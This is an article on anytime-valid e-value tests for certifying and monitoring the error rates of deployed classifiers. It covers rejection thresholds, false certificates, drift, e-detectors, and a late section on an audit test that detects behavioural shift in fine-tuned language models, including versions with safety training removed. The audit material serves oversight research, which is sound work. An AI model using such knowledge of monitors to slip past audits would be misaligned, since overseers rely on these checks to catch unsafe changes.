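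Repeated random flips can extract only limited evidence from the same samples. At the 10% significance level, a batch whose real average beats every random flip can multiply the wealth by at most about 10.5, however many samples it holds. Rejection requires a wealth of 10, so one such batch can be just enough, but a tester who has already lost wealth needs more than one.

In one run with useful simulated data, the test started with a batch of 200 and rejected after 680 samples, which is consistent with a failed first batch followed by two of 240. A test that bet on the mean difference sample by sample needed about 1,410. Most of this gain should not be credited to batching, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. Rejecting symmetry, the batch test's null hypothesis, does not prove that the average loss improved, so Tao and colleagues also have to assume that the simulated data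 cannot make the model worse. A safety certificate is a claim about the average loss, so a test of symmetry cannot replace the certification test. The rule for enlarging batches does carry over.

A tester who cannot decide on a batch size can divide the starting wealth among several. Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022) run several batch sizes in parallel and average the results in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting*. For example, a tester could give a third of the wealth each to batches of 64, 128 and 256, and read the average every 256 samples, when all three have just finished a batch. The average is at least a third of the wealth that the best batch size alone would have produced, so the loss in log wealth over the whole test is at most ln 3, or about 1.1. Averaging is less favourable when noise is added for privacy, because every record then affects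 three published numbers and the privacy budget has to cover them all.

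## What the rejection level promises and what it costs

The level α bounds the probability that an unsafe model passes. If a model's true error rate is at least 5%, the wealth in a certification test has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The share of certified models that are unsafe also depends on how many unsafe models were tested, so people may be badly wrong when they conclude, as they often do, that a certified model has at least a 95% chance of being safe.

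### Why half the certificates can be false

Suppose a buyer tests 100 candidate models. Five are safe, and all five are certified. The other 95 have an error rate of exactly 5%, so they should not pass. At α = 5%, up to 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 of them are expected to pass. At that upper limit, the buyer gets 9.75 certificates on average, and nearly half are false, even though each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail.

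Limiting the number of labels barely changes these results. With at most 300 labels per model and λ = 0.632, the e-value test certifies 74% of models with a 2% error rate and 3.6% of those with a 5% error rate. If the five safe models have a 2% error rate, the buyer can expect 3.7 true certificates and 3.4 false ones.

The proportion of false certificates depends on how many of the candidates are safe. If 50 of the 100 models were safe and all 50 passed, at most 2.5 of 52.5 certificates would be false, or about 5%, but if no models were safe, every certificate would be false.

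The share of false certificates also depends on how unsafe the bad models are. With λ = 0.632 and no limit on labels, a model with a 6% error rate passes about 1.1% of the time, and one with an 8% error rate passes less than 0.1% of the time. If all 95 bad candidates had error rates of 6%, about 17% of the certificates would be false. If they all had error rates of 8%, less than 2% would be false.

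The buyer therefore needs an estimate of the share of candidates that are safe to work out the probability that a certified model is safe. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (Hemerik and Koning, 2024) points out that a significance test never gives the probability that a null hypothesis is false, whereas a Bayesian analysis does but requires choosing a prior. A buyer who has no such estimate but suspects that most candidates are unsafe can lower α. In the original example, α = 1% cuts the share of certified models that are unsafe from 49% to at most 16%, and α = 0.1% cuts it to 2%.

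### A stricter level is cheap and a narrow gap is expensive

The earlier figure of 247 labels for a 2% model came from dividing ln 20 by the growth rate. For any level α and growth rate g, the number of samples needed is about

n ≈ ln(1/α) / g.

The table applies this to a threshold of 5%, using the best bet for each error rate.

| True error rate | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 | 186 | 279 |
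| 2% | 247 | 379 | 569 |
| 3% | 613 | 943 | 1,414 |
| 4% | 2,659 | 4,087 | 6,131 |

For a model with a 2% error rate, cutting the risk of a false certificate (α) by a factor of 50, from 5% to 0.1%, multiplies the number of labels needed by only 2.3. Each further tenfold cut adds 190 labels. But if α stays at 5% and the true error rate is 4% instead of 2%, the number of labels rises nearly elevenfold. Certifying a model with a 2% error rate at α = 0.1% takes fewer labels than certifying one with a 3% error rate at α = 5%.

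Simulations from finance show the same pattern. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, studied tests of whether a bank underestimates its expected shortfall, which is the average loss on its worst days. In one set of simulations, the bank's forecasts were too low by a constant factor. When the forecasts were half the correct values, detecting this 80% of the time required 33 days of data with a rejection threshold of 3.5 and 59 days with a threshold of 20. When they were 90% of the correct values, it required 974 and 1,610 days. Raising the threshold nearly sixfold therefore required less than twice as much data, while reducing the forecast error from 50% to 10% required 27 to 30 times as much.

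A developer struggling to certify a model with a 3% error rate gains less from a more lenient level than from improving the model. Raising α from 5% to 10% lowers the expected number of labels from 613 to 471. Reducing the error rate to 2% while keeping α at 5% lowers it to 247.

### Why the real rate of false certificates is often below α

Markov's and Ville's inequalities have to cover every way the wealth could behave, including the worst. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* gives an equation that shows where the unused part of α goes:

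b × P + V + D + R = 1.

Here b is the wealth needed to reject, and P is the probability of reaching it within a planned number of samples. V is the average overshoot beyond b, counting tests that never reach it as zero. D is the average loss from unfavourable bets before the wealth reaches b. R is the average wealth remaining at the end, counting tests that reached b as zero. P equals 1/b only if V, D and R are all zero.

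For a model with an error rate of exactly 5%, the bets are fair and D is zero. With λ = 0.632, b = 20 and at most 300 labels, R is 0.26, which is also the probability that the test fails to certify a model with a 2% error rate within 300 labels. The paper proves that these two numbers are always equal when the wealth is a likelihood ratio. The remaining 0.74 comes from tests whose wealth reached 20. Their average wealth when they stopped was about 20.3, so they make up 0.74/20.3, or 3.6%, of all tests. Without a limit on labels, R falls to zero and this share rises to 1/20.3, or 4.9%.

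If the true error rate is 6%, each bet loses 0.6% of the wealth on average. D is then positive, so such a model passes only 1.1% of the time. The 5% bound is nearly exact only when the model's error rate is right at the threshold and the test may run indefinitely.

Overshoot is small in a certification test because a correct answer raises the wealth by only 3%. In a breach test, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.6, so it can jump from just below 20 to almost 32. Without a limit on labels, the real false-alarm rate is therefore between 3.1% and 5%. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) describes a general way to use what the overshoot wastes. A tester can do something similar by hand by betting less as the wealth nears 20. At a wealth of 15, a bet of λ = 0.36 is enough for one error to bring the wealth to 20, and a correct answer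 then reduces the wealth by 1.8% instead of 3.2%.

### Lower thresholds for a test with a fixed end

A tester who promises to stop after a certain number of labels can reject at a lower wealth. *The Exact Ville Identity* gives a coin example where the null hypothesis is 50% heads and the alternative is 60%. Over 150 tosses, a wealth threshold of 20 gives a false-rejection rate of 2.95% and detects the biased coin 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 13.2 raises the false-rejection rate to just under 5% and the detection rate to 71%.

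If the certification test with λ = 0.632 uses at most 300 labels, its rejection threshold can fall from 20 to 15.4. A model with a 5% error rate then passes 4.9% of the time, and a model with a 2% error rate passes 77% of the time instead of 74%. A tester who is willing to stop at 300 labels does better with the exact test or three planned looks, which certify 85% and 86% of models with a 2% error rate. If the tester continues past 300 labels with the lower threshold, the risk of a false certificate rises towards 6.4%.

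With 0-1 losses, the tester only has to check the threshold against an error rate of exactly 5%, because more errors can only lower the wealth. Graded losses are harder because many different distributions have a mean of 5%, and the threshold must be high enough for all of them.

When testers can't calculate the threshold exactly, they can estimate it by simulation. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) sets it from the highest wealth reached in independent runs where the null hypothesis is known to be true. The guarantee again holds only up to a fixed number of samples. The simulated threshold can also be too low. In another coin example in *The Exact Ville Identity*, simply counting crossings in two million simulated runs gave a threshold of 14.3, when the correct one was 16.7.

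A lower threshold can also stay valid without any time limit, but only by making up for overshoot, the amount by which the e-value exceeds the threshold when it first crosses it. In one test on waiting times, using 16 instead of 20 saved 7% of the observations. In the certification test, the lower threshold would be about 19.7, so the tester may as well use 20.

### Shafer's rule and conditions on shape

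Other proposals for lower thresholds do not require the test to have a fixed end. The statistician Glenn Shafer suggested translating a p-value p into a betting score of 1/√p − 1. At levels of 10%, 5% and 1%, this rule gives rejection thresholds of 2.2, 3.5 and 9. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), Shafer himself had called any translation between the two scales arbitrary. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, welcomed the rule because it roughly matches an old rule of thumb for Bayes factors. *There are natural scores* (2021), another comment on Shafer's work, objects that the formula appears to have no justification.

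Oestmann and Dickhaus tested these thresholds on correct forecasts, with 10,000 simulated runs of up to 1,000 days for each kind of data. With a threshold of 3.5, the test falsely rejected in 2.9% to 3.7% of runs, depending on how the losses were distributed. Since this is below 5%, they recommend the lower thresholds in practice.

That recommendation does not carry over to certifying a classifier. With λ = 0.632, the wealth passes 3.5 after 41 correct answers in a row. A model with a 5% error rate gets its first 41 answers right 12% of the time, and if testing continues without limit, it passes about 28% of the time. Averaging over many bets doesn't solve the problem, because the uniform mixture needs only 42 correct answers. The financial test probably looks safer because its bets are based on past data and stay small when the forecasts are right. Shafer's formula turns a p-value into a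 valid e-value, but that is no reason to expect reversing it to turn an e-value into a valid p-value.

Blier-Wong and Wang (2024) prove in *Improved thresholds for e-values* that lower thresholds are valid when the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis has a suitable shape. Markov's inequality is exact only for an e-value that equals 1/α with probability α and 0 otherwise, and assuming a smoother distribution rules out this case. If the e-value's probability density is decreasing or has a single peak, the threshold can be roughly halved for small α, from 20 to 10 at the 5% level. If the density of the e-value's logarithm is decreasing, or is symmetric around a single peak, the threshold can be divided by about 2.7.

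Blier-Wong and Wang note one exception, which is that an algorithm that stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α can produce exactly the worst case. A certification test that runs until it succeeds stops this way. If the tester stops at a wealth of 10 instead of 20, a model with a 5% error rate eventually passes nearly 10% of the time. At a single look after 300 labels, a wealth of 10 requires at most 7 errors, and the same model makes that few only 1.6% of the time. A lower threshold can therefore be safe for one planned look but unsafe for a running test with the same bets.

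In *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume a known limit L on how steeply a single e-value's density can rise or fall. The threshold at the 5% level is then about 11.3 if L is 1, and 19.1 if L is 100. For a running test, they keep the threshold at 20 and change the factors instead, ignoring weak evidence and giving more weight to strong evidence. This also assumes that the limit holds for each new factor given the past, and that the density is zero at zero. They tried the method on share prices and state that the historical data did not establish these assumptions.

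The assumptions are false for a classifier scored by 0-1 loss, because each factor takes only two values (1.032 and 0.4 with the usual bet) and so has no density. Also, with the setting Shen and colleagues use in their experiments, the method gives extra weight only to factors above 1.043, and a correct answer gives a factor of 1.032.

None of these proposals would save much. For a model with a 2% error rate, halving the threshold from 20 to 10 reduces the expected number of labels from 247 to 190. 1/α remains the sensible threshold unless the tester can verify the extra assumptions.

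### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Suppose a developer wants a certificate at the 5% level. After 141 labels, the model has made 2 errors and the wealth is 12. The developer points out that 12 exceeds 10, the threshold for the 10% level, and asks for a certificate at that level instead.

With p-values, choosing the level after seeing the data is unsafe. Hemerik and Koning describe a researcher who claims the 0.5% level if the p-value is that low and uses the 5% level otherwise. Whenever this researcher picks the 0.5% level, the test is certain to reject, even if the null hypothesis is true. Hemerik and Koning divide the false-rejection rate when each level is chosen by the level itself, then average this ratio over the researcher's choices. A valid test has an average of at most 1. This researcher's average is 1.9, and it becomes infinite for someone who always claims the smallest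 level the p-value allows.

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) shows that e-values can limit the expected harm from mistakes, rather than their frequency. Each possible action has a loss, which is the harm it does if the null hypothesis is true, and the people responsible set a limit on the expected loss. They may then take any action whose loss is at most the e-value times that limit. Because the e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, the expected loss stays within the limit. This holds even if somebody proposes the actions only after seeing the data.

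The corresponding rule for p-values fails. In Grünwald's example, three increasingly drastic actions have losses of 20, 100 and 500 times the limit, and the decision-maker takes the most drastic one whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is within the limit. Under a true null hypothesis the expected loss is

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

times the limit. If the choice of actions on offer also depends on the data, it can reach 3 times the limit or more.

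In these terms, a false certificate at level α has a loss of 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 10 at the 10% level. The developer's wealth of 12 is enough for an action with a loss of 10. A hospital could reasonably respond with a smaller trial, in which an unsafe model would do half as much harm as in full use. But if the 10% certificate gives the developer the same right to full deployment as the 5% one, the loss is still 20, and a wealth of 12 is not enough. A hospital that always accepted a wealth of 10 instead of 20 for full deployment would in effect be running a 10% test, and its expected loss could reach 20 × 0.10 = 2, twice the limit.

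The guarantee also doesn't mean that this certificate has at most a 10% chance of being false. The developer asked for the 10% level because the wealth had already passed 10, so the request was bound to succeed whether or not the model was safe. If certificates require no minimum wealth, false ones can also be very frequent. A developer willing to accept any level could ask for a certificate at the 97% level after a single correct answer, when the wealth is 1.03. A model with a 5% error rate would get one at least 95% of the time. The expected loss would still be below 1, because a false certificate at such a weak level adds very little loss.

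In *Axioms for validity*, Koning (2026) argues that this kind of average is the right way to extend α to levels chosen from the data. Koning proves that it is the only criterion that depends solely on how often each decision is reported, agrees with the usual definition when the level is fixed, and treats a random choice between valid tests as valid and a random choice between invalid tests as invalid. Some researchers instead require that the probability of a false rejection not exceed the average level reported. Koning shows that a tester can meet this requirement and still falsely reject "at the 5% level" about half the time, by reporting a level close to 100% after every failure to reject to raise the average.

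Grünwald's rule applies to the wealth when the tester stops. It doesn't apply to an earlier peak, because the peak is not an e-value. If the developer's next answer is wrong, the wealth drops from 12 to 4.8 and no longer supports a 10% certificate. If the developer had fixed the 10% level in advance, the certificate earned when the wealth reached 10 would have remained valid.

Continuing to test is a better option for the developer than accepting a weaker certificate. With the same bet, 17 more correct answers in a row would raise the wealth from 12 to just over 20, and a model with a 2% error rate has a 71% chance of getting 17 in a row. Even if the model makes another error, the developer can keep testing at the original 5% level.

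## When the error rate changes over time

The claim that a classifier's error *stays* below 5% is partly about the future. The calculations so far have assumed that every sample comes from the same population. If that population is static, the conclusion of a certification test holds indefinitely, as Timans, Verma and colleagues note in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). But hospitals buy new cameras, users phrase requests in new ways and developers update their models, so the error rate may rise after the test or even during it.

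Let Rₜ be the expected loss on sample t given everything that happened before it. We call this the error rate at time t. The certification test remains valid, but its null hypothesis is now that Rₜ is at least 5% at *every* time. Rejecting it shows only that the error rate was below 5% at some time up to then. A model that errs on 1% of inputs passes after about 121 labels. If its error rate jumps to 10% the next day, the certificate is still correct, but the model no longer meets the 5% threshold.

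### Now, on average, or always

People who say that an error rate stays below a threshold may have any of three targets in mind: the error rate now, the average so far, or the error rate at every time. The average so far is

R̄ₙ = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and a model has an error rate of 2% for 1,280 samples and then 10% for the next 700. Its current error rate is twice the limit, but its average so far is 4.8%, which is within the limit. The claim that its error rate has always been below 5% has been false since sample 1,281.

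A breach test can refute the claim that a model is always below the threshold, but no amount of data can establish that claim. Suppose one model is perfect and another is perfect except on a single unknown sample, where its error rate is 5%. Their losses are identical at least 95% of the time, so a test that passes the flawed model at most 5% of the time can pass the perfect one at most 10% of the time. If that sample comes after the test, the losses during the test are always identical, and the test can pass the perfect model at most 5% of the time. Any certificate about the future therefore needs an assumption about how fast the error rate can change.

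The average error rate so far can be certified, but only with suitable bets. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), which tests whether one forecaster is better than another, illustrates the risk with a forecaster that is slightly better than its rival every seventh day and much worse on the other six. A powerful test will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, which is correct but misleading because the forecaster is worse on average.

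The same can happen with a classifier whose error rate is 1% on Sundays and 8% on other days. A tester who bets only on Sundays, with λ = 0.842, will certify it after about 121 Sunday samples. Every bet is predictable, and the error rate is below 5% on Sundays, but the model should not pass because its error rate averages 7% over the week.

Using the same λ for every sample prevents this. The expected value of factor i is 1 + λ(θ − Rᵢ). If we divide each factor by its expected value, the product of the results is a fair game, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester's wealth is this fair game multiplied by

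(1 + λ(θ − R₁)) × … × (1 + λ(θ − Rₙ)).

For a given average, a product of nonnegative numbers is largest when they are all equal. This product is therefore at most (1 + λ(θ − R̄ₙ))ⁿ, which is at most 1 whenever the average error rate so far is θ or more. So the chance that the wealth is ever 20 or more while the average error rate so far is at least 5% is at most 5%.

The argument also covers a mixture of constant bets, because it applies to each bet in the mixture. It doesn't cover rules that re-estimate λ from past losses, such as GRAPA. This is a good reason to prefer the mixture for certification when the error rate may drift.

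### Carrying a certificate forward

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) show what is needed to use a certificate after the test. They study robots that steer around obstacles using an imperfect model of their own motion. The controller adds a safety margin to allow for the model's mistakes. A large margin is safe but slows the robot, so the controller should use the smallest safe margin.

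For each candidate margin, the controller records a loss of 1 when the model's mistake exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise. It then runs the certification test described here, with a mixture of constant bets. Trakas and colleagues state that the guarantee concerns past observations, so a certificate shows that the risk was below the limit at some earlier time, but not when, or whether it still is. They illustrate this with simulated share prices, where the loss is 1 on days when the price falls by more than a chosen margin. With the limit and level both at 5%, a margin of 2.3% was certified on day 725, by which time the price had fallen by more than that margin on 21 days. The risk was below 5% on day 725 but later rose above it again.

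They leave a buffer below the risk limit. If the controller may accept a risk of up to 30%, it certifies margins against a stricter limit, such as 25%. It then uses a certified margin only while it can show that the risk is no more than 5 percentage points above its level at any moment of the test. The bound on this increase depends on how far the robot's position and controls have moved from those during the test, plus an allowance for changes in outside disturbances. When the bound exceeds the buffer, the controller looks for another usable certificate. If there is none, it returns to a large margin already known to be safe.

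Trakas and colleagues simulated 200 trips through a maze for each version of the method. No version with a buffer was ever found using a margin whose risk exceeded 30%. Two other methods, which target only the average frequency of mistakes, exceeded 30% at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of trips. The benefit of certification depended on how tightly the rise in risk could be bounded. In one setting, the crudest bound left the average margin at 97% of the maximum, so the robot gained almost nothing, while the tightest bound reduced it to 52%.

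A classifier's operator could do the same by certifying that the error rate is below 3% now and claiming later that it is below 5%, if the error rate cannot rise by more than 2 points in between. Certifying against 3% instead of 5% would raise the number of labels needed from 247 to about 1,540 for a model with a 2% error rate, and from 121 to 325 for a model with a 1% error rate. Justifying the 2-point limit is harder than collecting the extra labels. Physics limits how fast a robot's situation can change, but nothing comparable limits how fast the messages users send to a chatbot can change.

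Most operators will have to renew the certificate with fresh labels, say every quarter, and watch for breaches in between. With constant bets, each new certificate covers the average error rate since its test began. In any quarter when that average never falls below 5%, the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 5%.

### Monitoring for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced the relative threshold described earlier, a baseline error rate plus a tolerance, so that a monitor would ignore harmless changes. Earlier monitors raised an alarm whenever new data stopped resembling the old data. But a classifier that separates two classes well may keep working when the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, and retraining it in that case would waste money.

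For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis that the average error rate so far never exceeds the threshold. Each time a label or batch arrives, possibly late, the monitor calculates a lower bound on this average that is valid at all times, and it raises the alarm when the bound exceeds the threshold. They warn that the betting bounds they use elsewhere assume a constant error rate, so they use an empirical Bernstein bound here.

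They tested the method on handwritten digits, feeding a small neural network batches of 50 images that were either clean or distorted. Over 50 runs per setting, only one of the three distortions, which moves the digit in a random direction, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. That distortion arguably looks the mildest to a human, so people cannot reliably judge a shift's harm by looking at the inputs. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs at three strengths. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and a miss meant that the set did not include the true label. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points.

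These experiments mostly show that the monitor separates large shifts from small ones. In nearly all of them, the shift was present from the first sample, so they provide little evidence about a model that fails after a long good record. One simulation instead changed the mix of classes gradually, in steps every 200 samples, and the monitor consistently detected the harm.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) later extended the method to models that keep updating themselves, so each loss comes from the version in use at the time. Timans and colleagues changed the target from the average error rate to the current one. Their null hypothesis is that the error rate is at most θ at every time, and they test it with the breach factor 1 + λ(L − θ). They describe the current error rate as the more challenging target and point out that the average can be calculated from the current rates,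 but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues defend the average because they want to detect lasting deterioration, not momentary violations.

The average error rate and the current error rate are both reasonable things to test, and the choice should depend on the harm. If errors cost money and the costs add up, the average determines the total cost. If each error injures someone, a 10% error rate today is unacceptable even if the rate was low last year.

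### Inertia

A monitor that tracks the average error rate reacts slowly after a long safe period. GLIDE, a Python library for evaluating AI systems, includes such a monitor, which averages the estimates from all batches so far and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds a fixed threshold. According to *Monitors*, a page of GLIDE's documentation, a brief spike hardly moves the average after a long stable run, and the alarm for a lasting drift comes later the longer the model has performed well.

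Suppose a model has a 2% error rate for 1,280 samples, or ten batches of 128, and then 10%. After m further samples, the average so far is

(1,280 × 0.02 + m × 0.10) / (1,280 + m).

The average passes 5% only when m exceeds 768, which takes six more batches. By then the model has made about 77 errors at its new rate. If the safe period had been ten times as long, the average would take ten times as long to pass 5%.

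Even then the alarm comes after a delay, because the monitor must first collect evidence that the average is above 5%. With a mixture of constant breach bets spread uniformly from 0 to 4, a typical test needs about 1,600 samples after the change. Zhang and colleagues measured such delays with one new true label per step. In an image task, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 800, or 760 when the monitor also used a second model's predictions as labels. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530, or 500 with the second model's predictions. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and a stricter level would have lengthened the delays.

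Wealth is also slow to respond to a change in the error rate. With λ = 1.053, the best constant bet for detecting a 10% error rate, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.039 per sample on average while the error rate is 2%, or about 50 over the safe period. After the change it rises by 0.0207 per sample. The wealth must first return to its starting value and then grow to 20, which takes about 2,570 samples, compared with 145 for a test that began at the change.

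Multiplying e-values from separate batches does not solve this. Suppose the tester restarts the same mixture in every batch, as in the forest-cover experiment. During the safe period, a typical batch lowers the logarithm of the wealth by 2.8, so ten batches shrink the wealth more than a trillionfold. After the change, each batch raises the logarithm by about 2.0. The test then needs about 16 batches, or roughly 2,000 samples, to raise the alarm, whereas a fresh test would need two batches.

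### Windows and restarts

The obvious remedy is to average only recent samples. If GLIDE's average covered only the latest 256, it would pass 5% after 96 samples at the new rate instead of 768. The documentation recommends such a window for detecting recent drift. However, a short window holds too few samples to reveal a small rise in the error rate. Each new window is also in effect a new test, so the original limit on false alarms no longer covers the whole monitoring period.

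Timans and colleagues use a window of recent losses to make their monitor react faster, and they warn that relying on fewer samples raises the chance of a false alarm. The 5% bound on false alarms still holds if the window affects only the choice of λ, because a bet based on recent losses is still predictable, but not if the monitor also drops old losses from the wealth.

Applying a window only to the bets can remove much of the inertia. The betting rule sets λ to zero whenever the recent error rate is below the threshold, so the wealth changes little while the model's error rate is low. With a window of 200 samples, the tester in the running example would typically start betting about 75 samples after the change. However, chance errors also trigger bets when the model is sound. With a window of 50, 3 errors are enough to start the betting, and a model with a 2% error rate has at least that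 many about 8% of the time. These bets lose wealth on average, and the losses add up over a long deployment. Because the bets vary, an alarm shows that the error rate exceeded 5% at some time, but not that the average error rate did.

Timans and colleagues ran each experimental setting 50 times, with the threshold and the level both at 10%. In one experiment, an image classifier had to flag photographs of a kind it had not been trained on, and the share of these photographs in the stream rose in steps. An alarm based on the raw average so far, with no allowance for chance, gave too many false alarms. All the betting monitors kept false alarms within the limit, and the product of breach factors stayed closest to the true error rate. In another experiment, on satellite images from the five years after the training data, the product had the shortest delays of the monitors that control false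 alarms.

Restarting the whole test is simpler, but the chance of a false alarm grows with each restart. If the model's error rate is exactly at the threshold, an operator who replaces the old test with a new 5% test every month has up to a 46% chance of raising a false alarm within a year.

To keep the total at 5%, the operator can give each new test a smaller share. Trakas and colleagues start new tests at regular intervals, let the old ones continue, and give test number r a level proportional to

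1 / ((r + 1) × ln²(r + 1)).

These shares add up to the chosen total and shrink slowly enough to remain useful. For a total of 5%, the first test rejects at a wealth of about 41, the tenth at about 2,700 and the hundredth at about 91,000. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, the delay grows much more slowly than these thresholds. At a growth rate of 0.0207, the hundredth test needs about 550 samples, compared with 145 for a test that rejects at a wealth of 20.

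### E-detectors

An operator who expects to monitor a model for years may need only that false alarms are rare, not a limit on the chance of *ever* raising one. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a method for this.

Imagine that a new bettor joins before every sample with a capital of 1, and that all the bettors place the same breach bet. Their total wealth is easy to update:

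Mₙ = (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + λ(Lₙ − θ)), with M₀ = 0.

Because a new bettor joins at every step with full starting capital, one has always just joined when the model begins to fail. The losses of earlier bettors therefore no longer matter, and the operator doesn't need to know when the change happened.

After n samples the bettors have paid in n, so their expected total wealth is at most n as long as the error rate is at most θ. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a nonnegative process M that satisfies E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] at every stopping time τ under the same condition. If the alarm sounds when M reaches A, then M_τ is at least A, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least A samples. By the same inequality, the chance of a false alarm within the first n samples is at most n/A.

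The usual limit of 20 is too low here, because it would allow a false alarm every 20 samples on average. With A = 10,000, a model exactly at the threshold averages at least 10,000 labelled samples before a false alarm, and the chance of one in the first 500 is at most 5%. The bettor who joins when the error rate rises to 10% needs about 446 samples to reach 10,000 alone, and the bettors' combined total reaches it sooner.

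The table shows how many samples pass after the error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, for safe periods of different lengths. The restarted tests begin every 128 samples, and the jump coincides with a restart.

| | No safe period | 1,280 safe samples | 12,800 safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average so far passes 5% (no alarm yet) | at once | 768 | 7,680 |
| Alarm from one constant bet | 145 | 2,570 | 24,400 |
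| Alarm from restarted tests sharing a 5% total | 179 | 390 | 553 |
| Alarm from e-detector with A = 10,000 | at most 446 | at most 446 | at most 446 |

Unlike the e-detector, the restarted tests bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues explain that under a guarantee this strict, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so no fixed limit on the delay holds for all deployments. For a model in long service, the e-detector seems the better choice if a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than automatic withdrawal. If an alarm would end a product for good, the operator may prefer the restarted tests despite their longer delays.

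A variant called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", tracks only the most successful bettor instead of the total. It dates from work on industrial quality control. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when both use the same limit, because the total always triggers the alarm at least as early. They demonstrate e-detectors on basketball results. An e-detector with A = 1,000 games picked up the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

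Podkopaev and Ramdas had already described how to turn their monitor into a detector of this type, by starting a separate test at each time and raising the alarm at the first rejection. At level δ, the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ samples, so here too a level of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 samples. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another method for detecting harmful shifts and shows that its expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

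### A test for changed behaviour in language models

Some changes have a known date because the developer makes them. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a developer fine-tunes a language model after somebody has evaluated it thoroughly. An auditor wants to determine from the model's answers alone whether its behaviour has changed.

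The auditor sends the same prompts to the original and the current model, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier batches, looks for differences between the two models' scores. If b and b′ are the two scores for a prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor accepts between the two score distributions, measured by the largest average gap that any permitted network could produce. Under the null hypothesis, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the factor is a valid e-value. The network's outputs stay strictly between −½ and ½, which keeps the wealth positive.

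Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten altered versions of each. With ε = 0 and a significance level of 5%, the test on Llama 3 detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Versions that had changed more were detected with fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

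Zero tolerance is often too strict, because harmless changes in settings also alter the scores. Even for a strict audit, Richter and colleagues therefore set the tolerance ε to the difference caused by changing how the model samples its words. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. The average toxicity rose, and at low tolerances the test always detected the change within 4,000 prompts. The most toxic version, trained on code description, stereotype detection and sentence rewriting, was more toxic than a version that other developers had trained to refuse less. In a separate check of translation quality, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model in nearly all runs after only 100 samples.

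In such an audit, a new test can begin with each update, which avoids the problem of inertia. Each test has its own chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who checks 20 harmless updates at the 5% level should expect up to one false alarm on average. The auditor also has to set the tolerance carefully, because it depends on estimated distances. For one of the fine-tuned models, 3 of 24 runs raised a false alarm at two tolerance settings. Richter and colleagues calculate that this could happen by chance up to 8.6% of the time if their estimate of the distance was exact.

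Unlike a breach test, this test detects any sufficiently large change in the scores, including an improvement, so a rejection does not show that the error rate is above 5%. Failing to reject does not renew an old certificate either. Richter and colleagues recommend the test as a screening tool to help auditors decide when a full evaluation is worthwhile. They add that it is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only on rare trigger inputs, and that nobody yet has a reliable scoring program for some of the most serious behaviours, such as deception.

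## Choosing among several models or decision cutoffs

Developers usually have several candidates to test, not just one. Suppose a developer submits twenty models, all with an error rate of exactly 5%, and the tester runs a separate certification test on each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and each uses its full 5%, the chance of at least one false certificate is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

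With the fixed bet λ = 0.632 and at most 300 labels per model, each model passes only 3.6% of the time, but at least one of the twenty passes 52% of the time. The level α bounds the risk only for a single test, so it doesn't cover choosing the best result out of twenty.

Observed error rates mislead in the same way. If each of the twenty models has a true error rate of 5% and is tested on its own 100 samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one makes 2 errors or fewer. A developer who reports only the best model would then report an observed error rate of 2% or less.

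If the tester scores all the models on the same inputs, their mistakes tend to overlap and the risk is usually lower. For twenty identical copies of one model, the risk would be only 5%. But the tester rarely knows how much the mistakes overlap, and in the worst case the twenty risks of 5% add up. The same is true of twenty confidence cutoffs for one model.

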